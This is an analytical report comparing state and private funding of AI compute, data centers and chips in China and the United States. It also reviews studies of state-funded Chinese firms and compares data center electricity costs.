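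The state broadcaster's report *“六张网”背后的资金密码* (央视新闻, 2026) says that 33 computing companies have agreed to invest 200 billion yuan in Huailai, a county northwest of Beijing that hosts data centers for the capital region. Private investors account for more than 80 percent of that sum. One of the companies, the data center company Chindata, received 113 million yuan from the Export-Import Bank, less than a quarter of the roughly 500 million yuan that infrastructure alone costs for a 50-megawatt building. Chindata's chief operating officer said the money greatly relieved the pressure on the company's finances, but also that demand was too strong to stop work and customers were pressing for delivery. Given that demand, Chindata could probably have found the money elsewhere, though perhaps later and at a higher cost.

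The same executive described the 113 million yuan as a loan, while the program's rules classify it as capital. Either way, the subsidy is only the discount Chindata gets on the financing. For example, if the bank charged two percentage points less than a private lender, Chindata would save about 2.3 million yuan a year.

### The $295 billion data center plan

In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a plan to spend 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centers. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including the AI chips. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. The total excluded spending by private companies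 such as Alibaba and Tencent. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the discussions were at an early stage and the details could change.

Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) replies that officials had used the same number in January 2025, when they projected that new data infrastructure would drive about 2 trillion yuan of total investment over five years. The two accounts disagree about whether the number is a projection of total investment, which includes whatever companies choose to spend, or a plan that the state would finance mainly with bonds. Such a plan would involve far more public money than any other Chinese AI program.

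Later official statements favor the first meaning. On July 31, an NDRC spokesperson said that computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) in new direct investment from 2026 to 2030, and that this development relies mainly on companies (Xinhua, *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan*, 2026). 刘 (2026), in *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*, attributes the larger number to a calculation by unnamed institutions, not a budget, and adds that the agency was still working out detailed plans with other departments and local governments. In December, 央视新闻 repeated the 4 trillion yuan figure and said that companies would do most of the investing. The government has thus endorsed the construction without publishing how much taxpayers will fund, and only Bloomberg's sources support the bond-financed version.

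### American federal money

Washington's largest direct program also concerns chips. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 appropriated $52.7 billion, with $39 billion for factories and most of the rest for research. The Commerce Department pays the grants in stages as companies meet agreed milestones. Its award to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, was worth up to $6.6 billion, about a tenth of the $65 billion the company then planned to invest in Arizona. The government has since exchanged some of Intel's grants for shares in the company.

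Companies that build chip factories can also claim a tax credit, which is separate from the $52.7 billion. The credit originally returned 25 percent of a factory's cost, and a July 2025 tax law raised the rate to 35 percent. Congress set no limit on the total, so its cost to the government depends on how much companies build. The credit does not cover data centers, so OpenAI asked the government to extend it to them.

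Data centers benefit from another part of the 2025 law. Normally a company deducts the cost of a server from its taxable profits over several years. The law lets it deduct the full cost in the first year. On $1 billion of servers, at the federal rate of 21 percent, the deduction cuts a profitable company's tax by $210 million that year. The company then pays more tax in later years than it otherwise would have, because it has no deductions left for those servers. The tax break is in effect an interest-free loan from the government, so a budget table that shows only the first year greatly exaggerates the benefit. The write-off covers most business equipment and favors AI companies only because they buy so much of it.

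Energy Department loans reach AI indirectly, through power plants. In November 2025 the department lent $1 billion to Constellation, a power company that is restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's output for 20 years. Constellation had announced the restart fourteen months before the loan, so the loan made a project that was already planned cheaper.

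Stanford's figures showed that federal research grants and purchases of AI services are small compared with private investment. The announced value of a government contract can also exceed what the government spends. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The $800 million total is a ceiling, and the department pays only for the work it orders. These payments are a subsidy only if the government pays more than the work is worth, although a startup may value having a large, reliable customer even without a subsidy.

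### State tax exemptions for data centers

State tax breaks are the fastest-growing form of American support. At least 36 states give them to data centers, according to Angelo (2026). States usually exempt companies that invest more than a set minimum from sales tax on servers, cooling systems and other equipment. The exemption can last for many years after construction (Fortune 2026), so owners also avoid the tax when they replace their servers, which they do every few years.

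Few of these exemptions have a limit on their total cost. At a 6 percent sales tax, a company that buys $1 billion of servers saves $60 million, and a company that buys ten times as many saves $600 million without any new vote by the legislature. States wrote their forecasts before AI companies began to buy at this rate:

- Virginia gave up $1.3 billion in fiscal 2024 and $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Virginia Tax Commissioner's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). Bloomberg Tax gives $1.6 billion for the second year, probably because it leaves out local taxes.
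- Ohio had forecast a loss of $136 million for fiscal 2025. The actual figure for 2025 was nearly $1.6 billion, Fortune (2026) reported in May.
- Texas expected in 2013 to lose at most $14 million in its next two-year budget. Gainey (2026), in *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits*, reports a projection of more than $3 billion for 2028 and 2029.
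- Georgia raised its estimate for fiscal 2026 more than sevenfold, to $2.5 billion, and expects almost $3 billion the year after.

The Georgia figures come from a July 2026 analysis by Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies and wants states to stop granting new ones. AutoInformed reprinted its findings, including that 14 states with such exemptions do not publish their full annual cost. The latest annual figures for Virginia, Ohio, Texas and Georgia total about $7.3 billion. A national total would be higher by an unknown amount.

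*Audits lag for Texas data centers getting sales tax break* (Cobler, 2026) found that Texas had audited only 20 of the 138 data centers that qualified for the tax break, and that six of the 20 had broken the program's terms. Kasia Tarczynska, who wrote the Good Jobs First analysis, told reporters for AJC's *DATA SURGE* (2026) that governments and auditors "are a few steps behind companies" in understanding what the exemptions cost.

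A few very large companies receive most of the benefit. In Virginia, 56 companies claimed the exemption in 2025, but the state's legislative auditor found that five had received 82 percent of its value, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a critic of the policy. Amazon took more than 83 percent of Indiana's exemption that year. In Ohio, affiliates of Google, Meta and Amazon are each due about $600 million over up to 40 years, Signal Ohio reports. These companies build frontier models or rent compute to developers who do, but they also use the same kinds of buildings to store photographs and run online shops. The tax records do not distinguish between these uses.

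The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), which summarizes a University of Georgia study, estimates that the state's data center tax exemption reduced its revenue by $474.2 million in fiscal 2025 and attributes 30 percent of Georgia's data centers to the exemption. If the other 70 percent bought a proportionate share of the equipment, the state gave up about $332 million for data centers that companies would have built there anyway. The 30 percent figure overstates the exemption's effect on total US computing capacity, because some of the companies it drew to Georgia would otherwise have built in another state.

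Audits elsewhere have reached different results. Virginia's legislative auditor calculated that each $1 million of uncollected tax generated 29 jobs and added $6 million to the state's economy (Scott (2026), in *JLARC*). A Washington State audit found that an exemption for urban data centers cost $42.4 million between 2023 and 2026 and produced 53 permanent jobs but no new data centers (Focal News' *Washington Data Center Tax Break Delivered 53 Jobs for $42 Million* (2026)). Washington's cost per job, $800,000, is more than twenty times Virginia's. Part of the gap must come from the method, since the Washington figure covers only permanent jobs. None of these figures measures compute, which a tax break could increase greatly while creating very few jobs.

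Defenders of the exemptions say they are not subsidies. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, and that treating servers the same way is ordinary policy. The principle is sound, because a sales tax on equipment becomes part of the price of whatever the equipment produces, and the customer then pays tax on the tax. But an exemption that starts only above a large minimum investment is not neutral, because a small firm pays tax on a server that Amazon buys tax-free. For those large buyers, the lost revenue is best treated as the upper limit of the subsidy, since the true amount depends on what the state would tax in a neutral system.

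Politicians are now reconsidering tax breaks for data centers. The Daily Signal's *States Increasingly Pulling Rug Out From Under Big Tech* reports that Ohio's governor stopped accepting new applicants in May 2026 and that Illinois, New Jersey and Washington have also moved to halt tax breaks. Virginia kept its exemption after a dispute that delayed the state budget, but will collect up to $1.2 billion from data centers through a temporary tax on electricity use, according to The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia’s Data Center Tax Debate* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* urges federal policymakers to bar data centers from all state and local incentives. If Georgia's 30 percent roughly holds in other states, most of the construction would continue without the tax breaks.

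### Private spending on both sides

In the United States, private spending is far larger than all of this public money. Estimates of what the largest technology companies plan to spend in 2026 range from about $670 billion to Trivium China's $760 billion. The estimates cover different companies, and the companies have changed their plans during the year. The spending includes data centers abroad and some that have little to do with AI. Even so, the $7.3 billion of tax that the four states forgo in a year equals only about 1 percent of it.

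Chinese technology companies spend much less than American ones. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and its chief executive has since said that it will spend more. Tencent's capital spending was about 77 billion yuan in 2024. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026. If a third of Alibaba's pledge is counted as one year's spending, the three companies' figures add up to roughly 360 billion yuan a year, or about $50 billion. The real total for 2026 is probably larger, because the figures cover different years and Alibaba's is rising, but this estimate would have to be more than ten times as large to match the American total.

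This advantage depends on investors, who can change their minds. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq index fell 5.5 percent in a day, and Reuters reported that investors were worried about how AI companies would finance their spending and whether that spending would pay off. Chip shares lost about a quarter of their value over October and November. Lower share prices do not cancel chip orders, and companies with large profits can keep building. Developers and data center firms that rely on selling new shares or borrowing have less protection.

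China has already been through such a retreat. Foreign investors took part in 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital by deal value in 2018 but only about 20 percent in 2023, as tensions with Washington grew and American rules on investment in Chinese AI approached. Beijing's campaign against its technology companies drove away domestic investors too. By 2024, venture fundraising was at its lowest in almost a decade, and state-owned capital made up 82 percent of the new money that investors put into funds, according to Wang. Part of the state funding therefore replaced private money that government policy had helped to scare off. The size of the state funds is weak evidence of whether Chinese startups have more capital than they would have had under calmer policies.

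### Why the totals cannot be subtracted

| Channel | Size | Promised or paid | Form | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: guidance funds | 7.7 trillion yuan by end of 2024 | Promised | Investment | Many industries |
| China: Big Fund, three phases | 687 billion yuan, 2014–2024 | Size of funds, not spending | Investment | Chips |
| China: national AI fund | 60 billion yuan, 2025 | Size of fund; overlaps with Big Fund | Investment | Young firms, from compute to robots |
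| China: national venture fund | 100 billion yuan, 2025 | Size of fund | Investment | Startups in several industries |
| China: compute vouchers | 600 million yuan in Shanghai, 2025 | Paid when a firm rents compute | Grant | Models and applications |
| China: policy-bank program | 800 billion yuan, 2026 | Paid | Project capital | Infrastructure, data centers, chip factories |
| China: data center plan | 2 trillion yuan over five years | Under discussion in June 2026 | State debt and funds, some private | Data centers |
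| US: CHIPS Act | $52.7 billion, 2022 | Appropriated; paid in stages | Mostly grants | Chips |
| US: chip factory credit | 35 percent of cost, no limit | Claimed after construction | Tax credit | Chips |
| US: equipment write-offs | No limit | Tax delayed | Tax break | All equipment, including AI servers |
| US: exemptions in four states | About $7.3 billion a year | Tax not collected | Tax break | Data centers |
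| US: Constellation loan | $1 billion, 2025 | Promised; repayable | Loan | Electricity |
| US: four defense contracts | Up to $800 million, 2025 | Ceiling | Purchase | Models |
| US: largest technology companies | $670–760 billion, 2026 | Planned | Private investment | Data centers and chips |
| China: Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance | About 360 billion yuan a year | Partly spent, partly planned | Private investment | Data centers and chips |

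Very little public money in either country goes directly to developers of frontier models. Governments mostly pay for chips, buildings and power, and developers benefit only if those inputs become cheaper or easier to get.

Subtracting the CHIPS Act's $52.7 billion from the $1.1 trillion in Chinese guidance funds does not give a meaningful measure of China's lead in public funding. The guidance funds accumulated commitments over two decades across dozens of industries, while Congress appropriated the CHIPS money in one law for one industry. About half of the Chinese commitments may never be paid out, and some of the rest is counted more than once because money passes from one fund to another.

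The legal form of support matters just as much. A company that receives a grant of 100 million yuan is 100 million better off. If a state fund instead pays 100 million for shares worth 80 million, the subsidy is only 20 million. Loans and early tax deductions also have a face value far above their benefit to the company. Wang notes that the Big Fund's third phase is about as large as the CHIPS appropriation, but cautions that the two are not directly comparable, because CHIPS is a finite package for companies, while the Big Fund buys shares within a wider system of subsidies and tax preferences. Counting only the subsidy in each form of support would shrink the Chinese figure most, since so much of it is investment. Adding what the totals leave out, such as tax breaks and free land from Chinese cities, would raise it again, but nobody has a reliable figure for those.

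Yearly spending on data centers allows a fairer comparison because it can include public and private money in both countries. The NDRC's forecast of 4 trillion yuan is about $118 billion a year, roughly a sixth of what the largest American companies plan to spend in 2026. Bloomberg notes that data centers cost less to build in China because labor, components and construction are cheaper. But to close the gap, each dollar would have to buy about six times as much in China as in the United States, and lower prices would not give Chinese developers the advanced chips they cannot buy.

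## What experiments and statistical studies show about state-funded firms

Measuring the effect of state funding requires estimating how the same firm would have done without it. Comparing funded firms with unfunded ones gives the wrong answer if officials choose firms based on their prospects. The money looks more effective than it is if they back firms that were going to grow anyway, and less effective if they rescue struggling ones. Strong firms may also turn down state funding. Economists call this problem selection, and studies of Chinese firms vary greatly in how well they deal with it.

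### How fund managers regard government money

Chinese venture funds have managers, who pick the startups, and outside investors, who supply the money. About half of these investors are wholly or partly owned by governments or state-owned companies. Researchers cannot tell from ordinary records whether managers want government money, because government investors are also larger than private ones and favor different regions and industries.

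*Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) used an experiment to test how fund managers view investors with government ties. In late 2019 the data company Zero2IPO sent a survey to 1,600 managers, and 688 responded. Each respondent rated 20 fictional investors from 1 to 10. A computer assembled the profiles at random from realistic phrases about size, location, focus and ownership, so investors with government ties were otherwise the same, on average, as those without. The managers knew the profiles were fictional, but they had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO promised to use the ratings to introduce them to real investors. They were told to assume that every investor already wanted to work with them.

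| Trait of the fictional investor | Who rated it | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Any government ties | All managers | −0.11 |
| Ties to central government | All managers | −0.33 |
| Ties to a provincial government | All managers | −0.11 |
| Ties to a local government | All managers | +0.11 (could be chance) |
| Any government ties | Private managers | −0.17 |
| Any government ties | Managers with a government owner | +0.02 (could be chance) |
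| At least 1 billion yuan already invested in funds | All managers | +0.15 |

The average effect is small. Government ties moved ratings by about a twentieth of their standard deviation, which was 2.0 points. Colonnelli and colleagues calculate that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million of investment to avoid a government investor. They get this figure by comparing the effect of government ties with the effect of an investor's size, and it is large because managers cared only slightly about size as well.

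Managers disliked central government money about three times as much as government money in general, and did not mind local government money. The best-performing private managers disliked government investors most. The gap between private and government-owned managers is less certain because it is not statistically significant at the usual level once the analysis accounts for some managers rating everyone higher. In a follow-up survey of 361 managers in 2021, the most common complaint was that government investors interfere in investment decisions, and the main attraction was better support from local government.

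These results suggest that something other than favoritism may explain why government investors put a disproportionate share of their money with managers that have a government owner. Those managers reported a median return of 23 percent, compared with 31 percent for private managers. Officials may be favoring their own, but the best private managers may also be turning government investors down. A review of earlier research, *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021), also reports lower returns for government-backed venture funds and notes that they may have goals other than profit.

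The experiment measured preferences, not startup performance. Its respondents ran larger and more successful funds than average, so they probably needed less help from the state. It also took place before Chinese venture fundraising collapsed. After the collapse, managers who disliked government investors may have had few others to ask for money.

### Police contracts and facial recognition

The state can also give AI firms inputs they cannot buy. Chinese police forces hold enormous amounts of video from street cameras, and a company that sells them facial-recognition software can use the video to train its algorithms. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, asked whether these companies then made more software for commercial customers such as shops. The companies might instead have made less, because police work could have taken up engineers who would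 otherwise have built commercial products.

The study linked 7,837 facial-recognition firms to about 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and to the official register of software releases. Firms that won government contracts were older than the others and had more than four times as much capital, so comparing them directly with the others would have been misleading. The study therefore compared only firms whose first contract came from a public security agency. The agency was in an area with more cameras per resident than the median for 387 of these firms, and in an area with fewer for 532. Both groups gained money, reputation and official contacts, but the 387 firms probably gained more data.

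After adjustment for trends common to all the firms, those in the low-camera group had released about 5.8 more commercial products three years after the contract than just before it, and those in the high-camera group about 7.7 more. The authors attribute the difference of 1.9 products (margin of error roughly 0.8 to 2.9) to data. It equals about 20 percent of the firms' commercial output before the contract. The high-camera firms also released 2.9 more government products than the low-camera firms, so the police work did not crowd out commercial work.

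Selection could still explain part of the difference. The high-camera firms were older, had more capital ($35.3 million on average, against $19.9 million) and had already released more software. The method controls for differences between firms that stay constant over time. Output in the two groups had also followed similar trends before the contracts, and adjusting for age, capital, past funding and past software hardly changed the estimate. None of these checks rules out the possibility that some firms won contracts in heavily monitored cities just as their prospects were improving for other reasons.

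The number of products is a crude measure of innovation. The study used a neural network to separate commercial products from government ones, and it identified the customer correctly only 72 percent of the time. The result held when counting only major releases, and when counting only video-analysis software, which needs the most data. Of the studies of Chinese AI firms covered here, this one provides the best evidence that state support caused firms to produce something they otherwise would not have. But the support was access to data through paid work, which is different from a grant or a cheap loan.

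### Which AI firms the state picks

In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced the investments of 1,863 government funds through up to four levels of ownership to companies that make goods or services. They found $184 billion invested in 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Their definition of AI is very broad. They searched company registrations for keywords such as "big data" and "automation" and found 1.4 million AI firms, few of which can have anything to do with frontier models.

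At the time of investment, the average firm that private funds picked had released three times as much AI software as the average firm that government funds picked. Government-backed firms then grew faster, with software output rising about 500 percent by the end of 2023, although privately backed firms still had the larger total. Percentages make gains look larger for firms that start small. A firm that goes from one product to six grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from three to fifteen grows by 400 percent but adds more than twice as many products.

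Government-backed firms also released far more software than firms with no venture funding, even after the authors adjusted for the firms' earlier records. They say this conflicts with theories that officials mostly waste such money or steer it to cronies, and it does weaken the crudest version of that criticism. But it doesn't show how much of the growth came from the money, because a fund that is good at spotting promising firms would produce the same result. The authors found signs of this skill among both government and private funds. Firms with an investor from their home region had earlier records similar to those of firms with an investor from elsewhere, but released more software after the investment.

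Of the 9,623 firms, 4,115 also received private venture capital, and the government invested first in about 71 percent of those cases. That percentage excludes the other 5,508 firms, which had state money but no private venture capital. If the 71 percent holds for all 4,115, private money followed in only about a third of the firms that the state backed first. Some of the firms without private money may have been too young to have raised it by 2023.

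Private investors were much more likely to invest in a firm after a government fund bought shares in it directly than after government money reached it through another fund. The difference was especially large for firms that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues conclude that investors respond to the government's choice of a firm as a signal, not to the money itself. Another possible explanation is that officials save direct investments for firms that were about to attract private money anyway. The researchers accept that private investors may be paying partly for political connections or opportunities for corruption.

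The experiment with fund managers offers some support for the signal explanation. In a parallel survey, Colonnelli and colleagues asked 312 outside investors to rate fictional fund managers. Managers who already had government investors scored 0.65 points higher, the largest effect of any trait in the survey. Government backing seems to attract other investors, even though many fund managers dislike the interference that comes with it.

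That still would not mean the state increases private investment in AI as a whole, since a private fund that follows the government into one firm has less to invest in others. Private funds may also follow the government into bad investments. *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* describes a 2017 study of China's 12th Five-Year Plan. The study found that venture funds' performance declined, with the decline concentrated among privately owned funds.

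### Cash subsidies and productivity

Research on Chinese subsidies across many more industries is less favorable. Since 2007, companies on China's stock exchanges have had to disclose the cash subsidies they receive. In *Picking Winners?*, Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022) used these disclosures for all listed companies outside finance from 2007 to 2018, when annual subsidies rose from $4 billion to $29 billion. They estimated each company's total factor productivity, the part of its sales that its workers, assets and purchased materials do not explain.

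Less productive companies tended to receive more money, and productivity then declined slightly further relative to other companies. Subsidies labeled for research and innovation had no detectable effect on productivity or even on research spending. Employment rose slightly in the year of a subsidy and tended to fall back in the next, which may mean that some companies hired people temporarily to qualify. Interviews in three eastern cities suggest another reason for the weak results. Companies increasingly hire brokers, who work out which subsidies a client can claim, fill in the forms and take a percentage of the money, so a company can collect subsidies without changing its plans.

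The paper calls its analysis largely descriptive. If officials subsidized a company because they expected its sales to fall, its productivity would decline after the subsidy even if the money helped. The productivity measure also uses sales revenue, so a company that passed its subsidy on to customers through lower prices would look less productive. The data cover only cash payments to listed companies, which leaves out cheap loans and land as well as most startups.

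Two studies of Innofund, a national fund that gives grants to small technology firms, show how much results can depend on the method. Branstetter and colleagues cite both in their review of research on the program. Guo, Guo and Jiang matched firms that received grants with similar firms that did not, and found that the grants increased patents, exports and sales of new products. Wang, Li and Furman used the program's internal records and a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants that barely qualified with applicants that barely missed. They found that grants had no effect on survival, patenting or later venture funding. The second method is usually more convincing, because firms on either side of a cutoff should be nearly alike, while matched firms may differ in unrecorded ways. However, it provides little evidence about the strongest applicants, who were never near the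 cutoff.

Productivity may also be the wrong measure for a government that wants technical progress. *Picking winners in China*, a separate study despite its similar title, found that subsidies lowered firms' economic performance but increased innovation in higher-technology industries. It found no support for expecting a few of the firms to make large breakthroughs, which could have made the trade-off acceptable to a government.

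*Industrial Policy in China*, an IMF working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), puts the cost of cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favored sectors at about 4 percent of China's GDP a year. Using an economic model, it also estimates that industrial policies, including trade and regulatory barriers, have lowered the country's total factor productivity by about 1.2 percent by moving labor and capital to less productive uses. For example, if an extra million yuan of equipment would earn 80,000 yuan a year at a subsidized firm and 120,000 at an unsubsidized one, each million that the subsidy draws to the first firm costs the economy 40,000 yuan a year. The 1.2 percent figure covers only this misallocation, so any benefit from learning or from research that spreads to other firms would have to be set against it.

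Cities may add to the waste when they copy each other's industrial policies. Fang, Li and Lu studied two decades of Chinese industrial policies. SCCEI, a Stanford research center, reports in its summary, *Mapping Two Decades of China’s Industrial Policies*, that firms in cities that imitated others' policies had lower revenue, profits and productivity. But those cities may have had weaker firms and less capable officials to begin with, and the summary also notes that they were less likely to adapt policies to local conditions.

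### What American audits add

American audits of data center tax exemptions examine additionality more directly, but they cover where companies build, not what they invent. Georgia's state audit estimates that the exemption accounts for 30 percent of the state's data centers. If so, of every $100 of equipment that companies buy tax-free, $70 worth would have come anyway. At a 6 percent sales tax, the state loses $4.20 on that $70, or 14 cents for each of the 30 extra dollars of equipment the exemption brings in.

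Georgia's 30 percent and the zero that Washington's auditors found for urban data centers may not apply to other states. An exemption can decide where a company builds when several sites have power and land available, but it may make no difference when only one does. Virginia's estimate of the jobs its exemption created also depends on a judgment about how many data centers would have come without it. If an analyst credits the exemption with all of the data centers when it attracted only 30 percent of them, the estimate will be more than three times the true number. Comparing states could help show how much exemptions matter, but most states now have one, and the rest may differ in power supply, land prices and other ways.

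Evidence on research grants is more encouraging. Branstetter and colleagues cite work, including Sabrina Howell's 2017 study of grants, suggesting that subsidies can increase research spending and innovation, especially at small, young firms. These are not the firms that gain most from data center exemptions.

### Why frontier models may be different

Facial recognition was unusually well suited to state help because it needed data that only the police could supply in such quantities. A language model learns mainly from text and computer code, much of which developers can collect from the internet, so a government contract is less likely to provide a decisive input. The police-contract study suggests that the state can speed firms up by supplying what they lack. Frontier developers in China are short of advanced chips, which a Chinese agency cannot hand over in the way it can share video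 it already has.

The results for manufacturers may be misleading in the other direction. According to Garcia-Macia and colleagues, subsidies tend to make firms produce too much. Research on Chinese shipbuilding by Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (also summarized by Branstetter and colleagues) found that subsidies greatly increased output and global market share but did little for innovation or long-term profits. That is a poor result in a cost-benefit analysis, but a subsidized chip industry that produced more than the market would pay for could greatly help an AI developer that cannot get enough chips. However, Chinese chipmakers face export controls on the equipment they need to expand, whereas shipyards could buy theirs.

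The average for 9,623 state-backed AI firms depends almost entirely on small companies that make applications, and it would hardly change if every frontier developer in China were removed from the data. A count of software releases gives a new frontier model the same weight as a program that counts shoppers. Most of the data also predate ChatGPT and the American controls on advanced chips. The contract records end in 2019 and the subsidy disclosures in 2018.

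I would therefore put little weight on any of these estimates as a forecast for frontier AI.

Compute vouchers offer a better test, because they pay for the input that developers lack. If a city scored its applicants and published the results, researchers could compare developers that narrowly won a voucher with those that narrowly missed. They could check whether the winners used more compute or only paid less for the same amount, and whether they released better models sooner.

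## What data centers pay for electricity

Industrial electricity costs about the same on average in China and the United States, but some data centers in northern and western China pay roughly half the American average. Region, contract terms and local policy contribute to that gap, and public records only partly show how much each one matters. Electricity makes up 60 to 70 percent of a data center's operating costs, according to China Daily's *Zhongwei's computing power industry enters new stage* (2026), but operating costs exclude chip purchases.

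### The parts of a Chinese bill

China Briefing estimates that the electricity itself accounts for about 60 percent of a business's power bill in China and use of the grid for about 30 percent. Line losses and the cost of running the system add about 5 percent, and surcharges for government funds make up the rest. At a total price of 0.60 yuan per kilowatt-hour (kWh), a business would pay 0.36 yuan for the electricity, 0.18 for the grid and 0.06 for everything else.

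Generators sell their power in provincial markets, where officials set a floor and a ceiling for the price. The government sets the grid fee according to how much income it allows the state-owned grid companies to earn. Large customers also pay for capacity. In Jiangsu, a wealthy coastal province, the largest users paid a standard rate of 0.556 yuan per kWh in May 2025, plus 41.6 yuan a month for each kilowatt of maximum demand. A data center running at constant power uses about 730 kWh per kilowatt in a month, so the capacity charge adds only 0.06 yuan per kWh, for a total of about 0.61. If the owner reserved capacity for growth and used 30 percent of it on average, the charge would add 0.19 yuan, for a total of 0.75. That case is realistic, since China Policy's *the AI+ energy action plan* quotes a power company engineer who says data centers in the northwest reach only 30 percent of their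 planned load by their fifth year.

Time of day affects the price even more. The same Jiangsu customer paid 0.957 yuan per kWh in peak hours and 0.233 in the cheapest hours. Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* reports that wholesale prices in Shandong and Sichuan have fallen below zero on windy, sunny afternoons. A data center with a fixed annual price does not benefit from these drops. Other customers would not get the full saving either, because many wind and solar farms have a guaranteed price. If the guarantee is 0.35 yuan per kWh and the market pays 0.25, the grid company pays the generator the 0.10 difference and recovers it from customers through the system charge.

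Some data centers buy from a nearby wind or solar farm over a dedicated line. *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*, by Zhao, Fan and Han, reports that a solar farm and a planned wind farm are expected to supply a computing park in Zhongwei, a desert city in Ningxia, for 0.36 yuan per kWh, about 20 percent below the local average. But Wang Yongzhen of the Beijing Institute of Technology, quoted by China Policy, says that power from direct connections still costs more than subsidized grid power. Both could be right, since Zhongwei has unusually good sun and wind and its price is a projection. Direct supply rarely meets all of a data center's demand. A computing base in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, has its own 300-megawatt wind, solar and storage station, but the station provides only about 40 percent of the electricity the base would use at full size. The base buys the rest through the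 market and the public grid.

### The parts of an American bill

American data centers pay for the same things, but different bodies set the prices. In much of the country, a single utility owns the power plants and the lines, and a state commission approves rates that cover the utility's costs and a profit. In states such as Texas and Ohio, large customers can choose who sells them electricity. The wholesale market largely determines the price of that energy, and a regulated company charges for delivery.

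Customers in the PJM region, which stretches from New Jersey to Illinois and includes the world's largest data center cluster in northern Virginia, also pay a capacity charge. PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available during peak demand, and it passes the cost on to the companies that supply customers. The auction price for the year starting in June 2024 was $28.92 per megawatt per day. It rose to $269.92 the next year and $329.17 the year after. In the December 2025 auction, the price for the year starting in June 2027 reached $333.44, the maximum PJM's rules allowed.

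A site responsible for one gigawatt of peak demand would pay about $11 million a year at the first of these prices and $122 million at the last. For a data center that draws constant power, the charge rises from 0.12 to 1.39 cents per kWh. The increase per kWh is larger for a household because it uses most of its electricity in a few hours of the day. If its average use is 40 percent of its peak, the charge rises from 0.3 to 3.5 cents per kWh.

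Prices also differ greatly between states. California's industrial price is three times that of Texas, according to *Nominal electricity end-user prices for the industrial sector in selected regions* by ACER, the European Union's energy regulator. The Texas price works out at roughly 6 cents per kWh.

### Why the published prices disagree

The table converts prices quoted in yuan at 6.74 to the dollar, the rate in August 2026.

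| Place | Cents per kWh | Date | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8.8 | 2024 | Average for industry, at an earlier exchange rate |
| United States | 8.3 | 2024 | State industrial averages, weighted by number of data center projects |
| Jiangsu | About 9 | May 2025 | Largest customers at constant demand, including grid and capacity charges |
| Qingyang, Gansu | 5.9 | May 2026 | Delivered price in a data center park |
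| Zhongwei, Ningxia | 5.3 | 2026, projected | Direct supply from solar and wind farms |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 4.4–5.2 | August 2026 | Price quoted for data centers |
| Chinese data centers | About 3 | Published March 2026 | Not stated |

The two national averages, from China Briefing and Epoch AI, are close, but neither measures what data centers pay. The Chinese figure covers factories of all kinds, including many in expensive coastal provinces. Epoch AI gives more weight to states with many data center projects, but it uses the price for all industrial customers in each state. The yuan has since strengthened, so the same Chinese price would now convert to about 9.4 cents.

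Taxes, by contrast, can make Chinese electricity look more expensive than it is. Chinese list prices usually include a 13 percent value-added tax, which most companies can reclaim, while American industrial averages generally leave out sales tax. If Ulanqab's price includes the tax, its data centers pay between 3.9 and 4.6 cents after reclaiming it.

Region explains most of the remaining price difference. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) gives Ulanqab's price as 0.30 to 0.35 yuan per kWh, about half of what a large customer pays in Jiangsu. Comparing Ulanqab with the American average compares one of China's cheapest locations with a mix of cheap and expensive states. Against Texas, where many developers are building, Ulanqab's price advantage shrinks to roughly 15 to 30 percent before any tax refund.

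*China's AI power play* (Huang and Spegele, December 2025) reported that some Chinese data centers paid less than half what American ones did for electricity. That is plausible for the cheapest sites. At the exchange rate then, 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour was about 4.2 cents, or half of Epoch AI's American figure.

The 3-cent figure is harder to accept as a full price. Zheng (2026), in *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race*, attributes it to calculations by *The Washington Post* and puts it at roughly a third of the American cost. Three cents is about 0.20 yuan, well below any delivered price in the table. It may cover only the electricity and not the cost of the grid. If electricity is 60 percent of the bill in Ulanqab, as it is on average in China, it costs between 0.18 and 0.21 yuan there. The figure could also describe a few sites with unusually large discounts. Either way,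 it is a poor estimate of what Chinese data centers generally pay.

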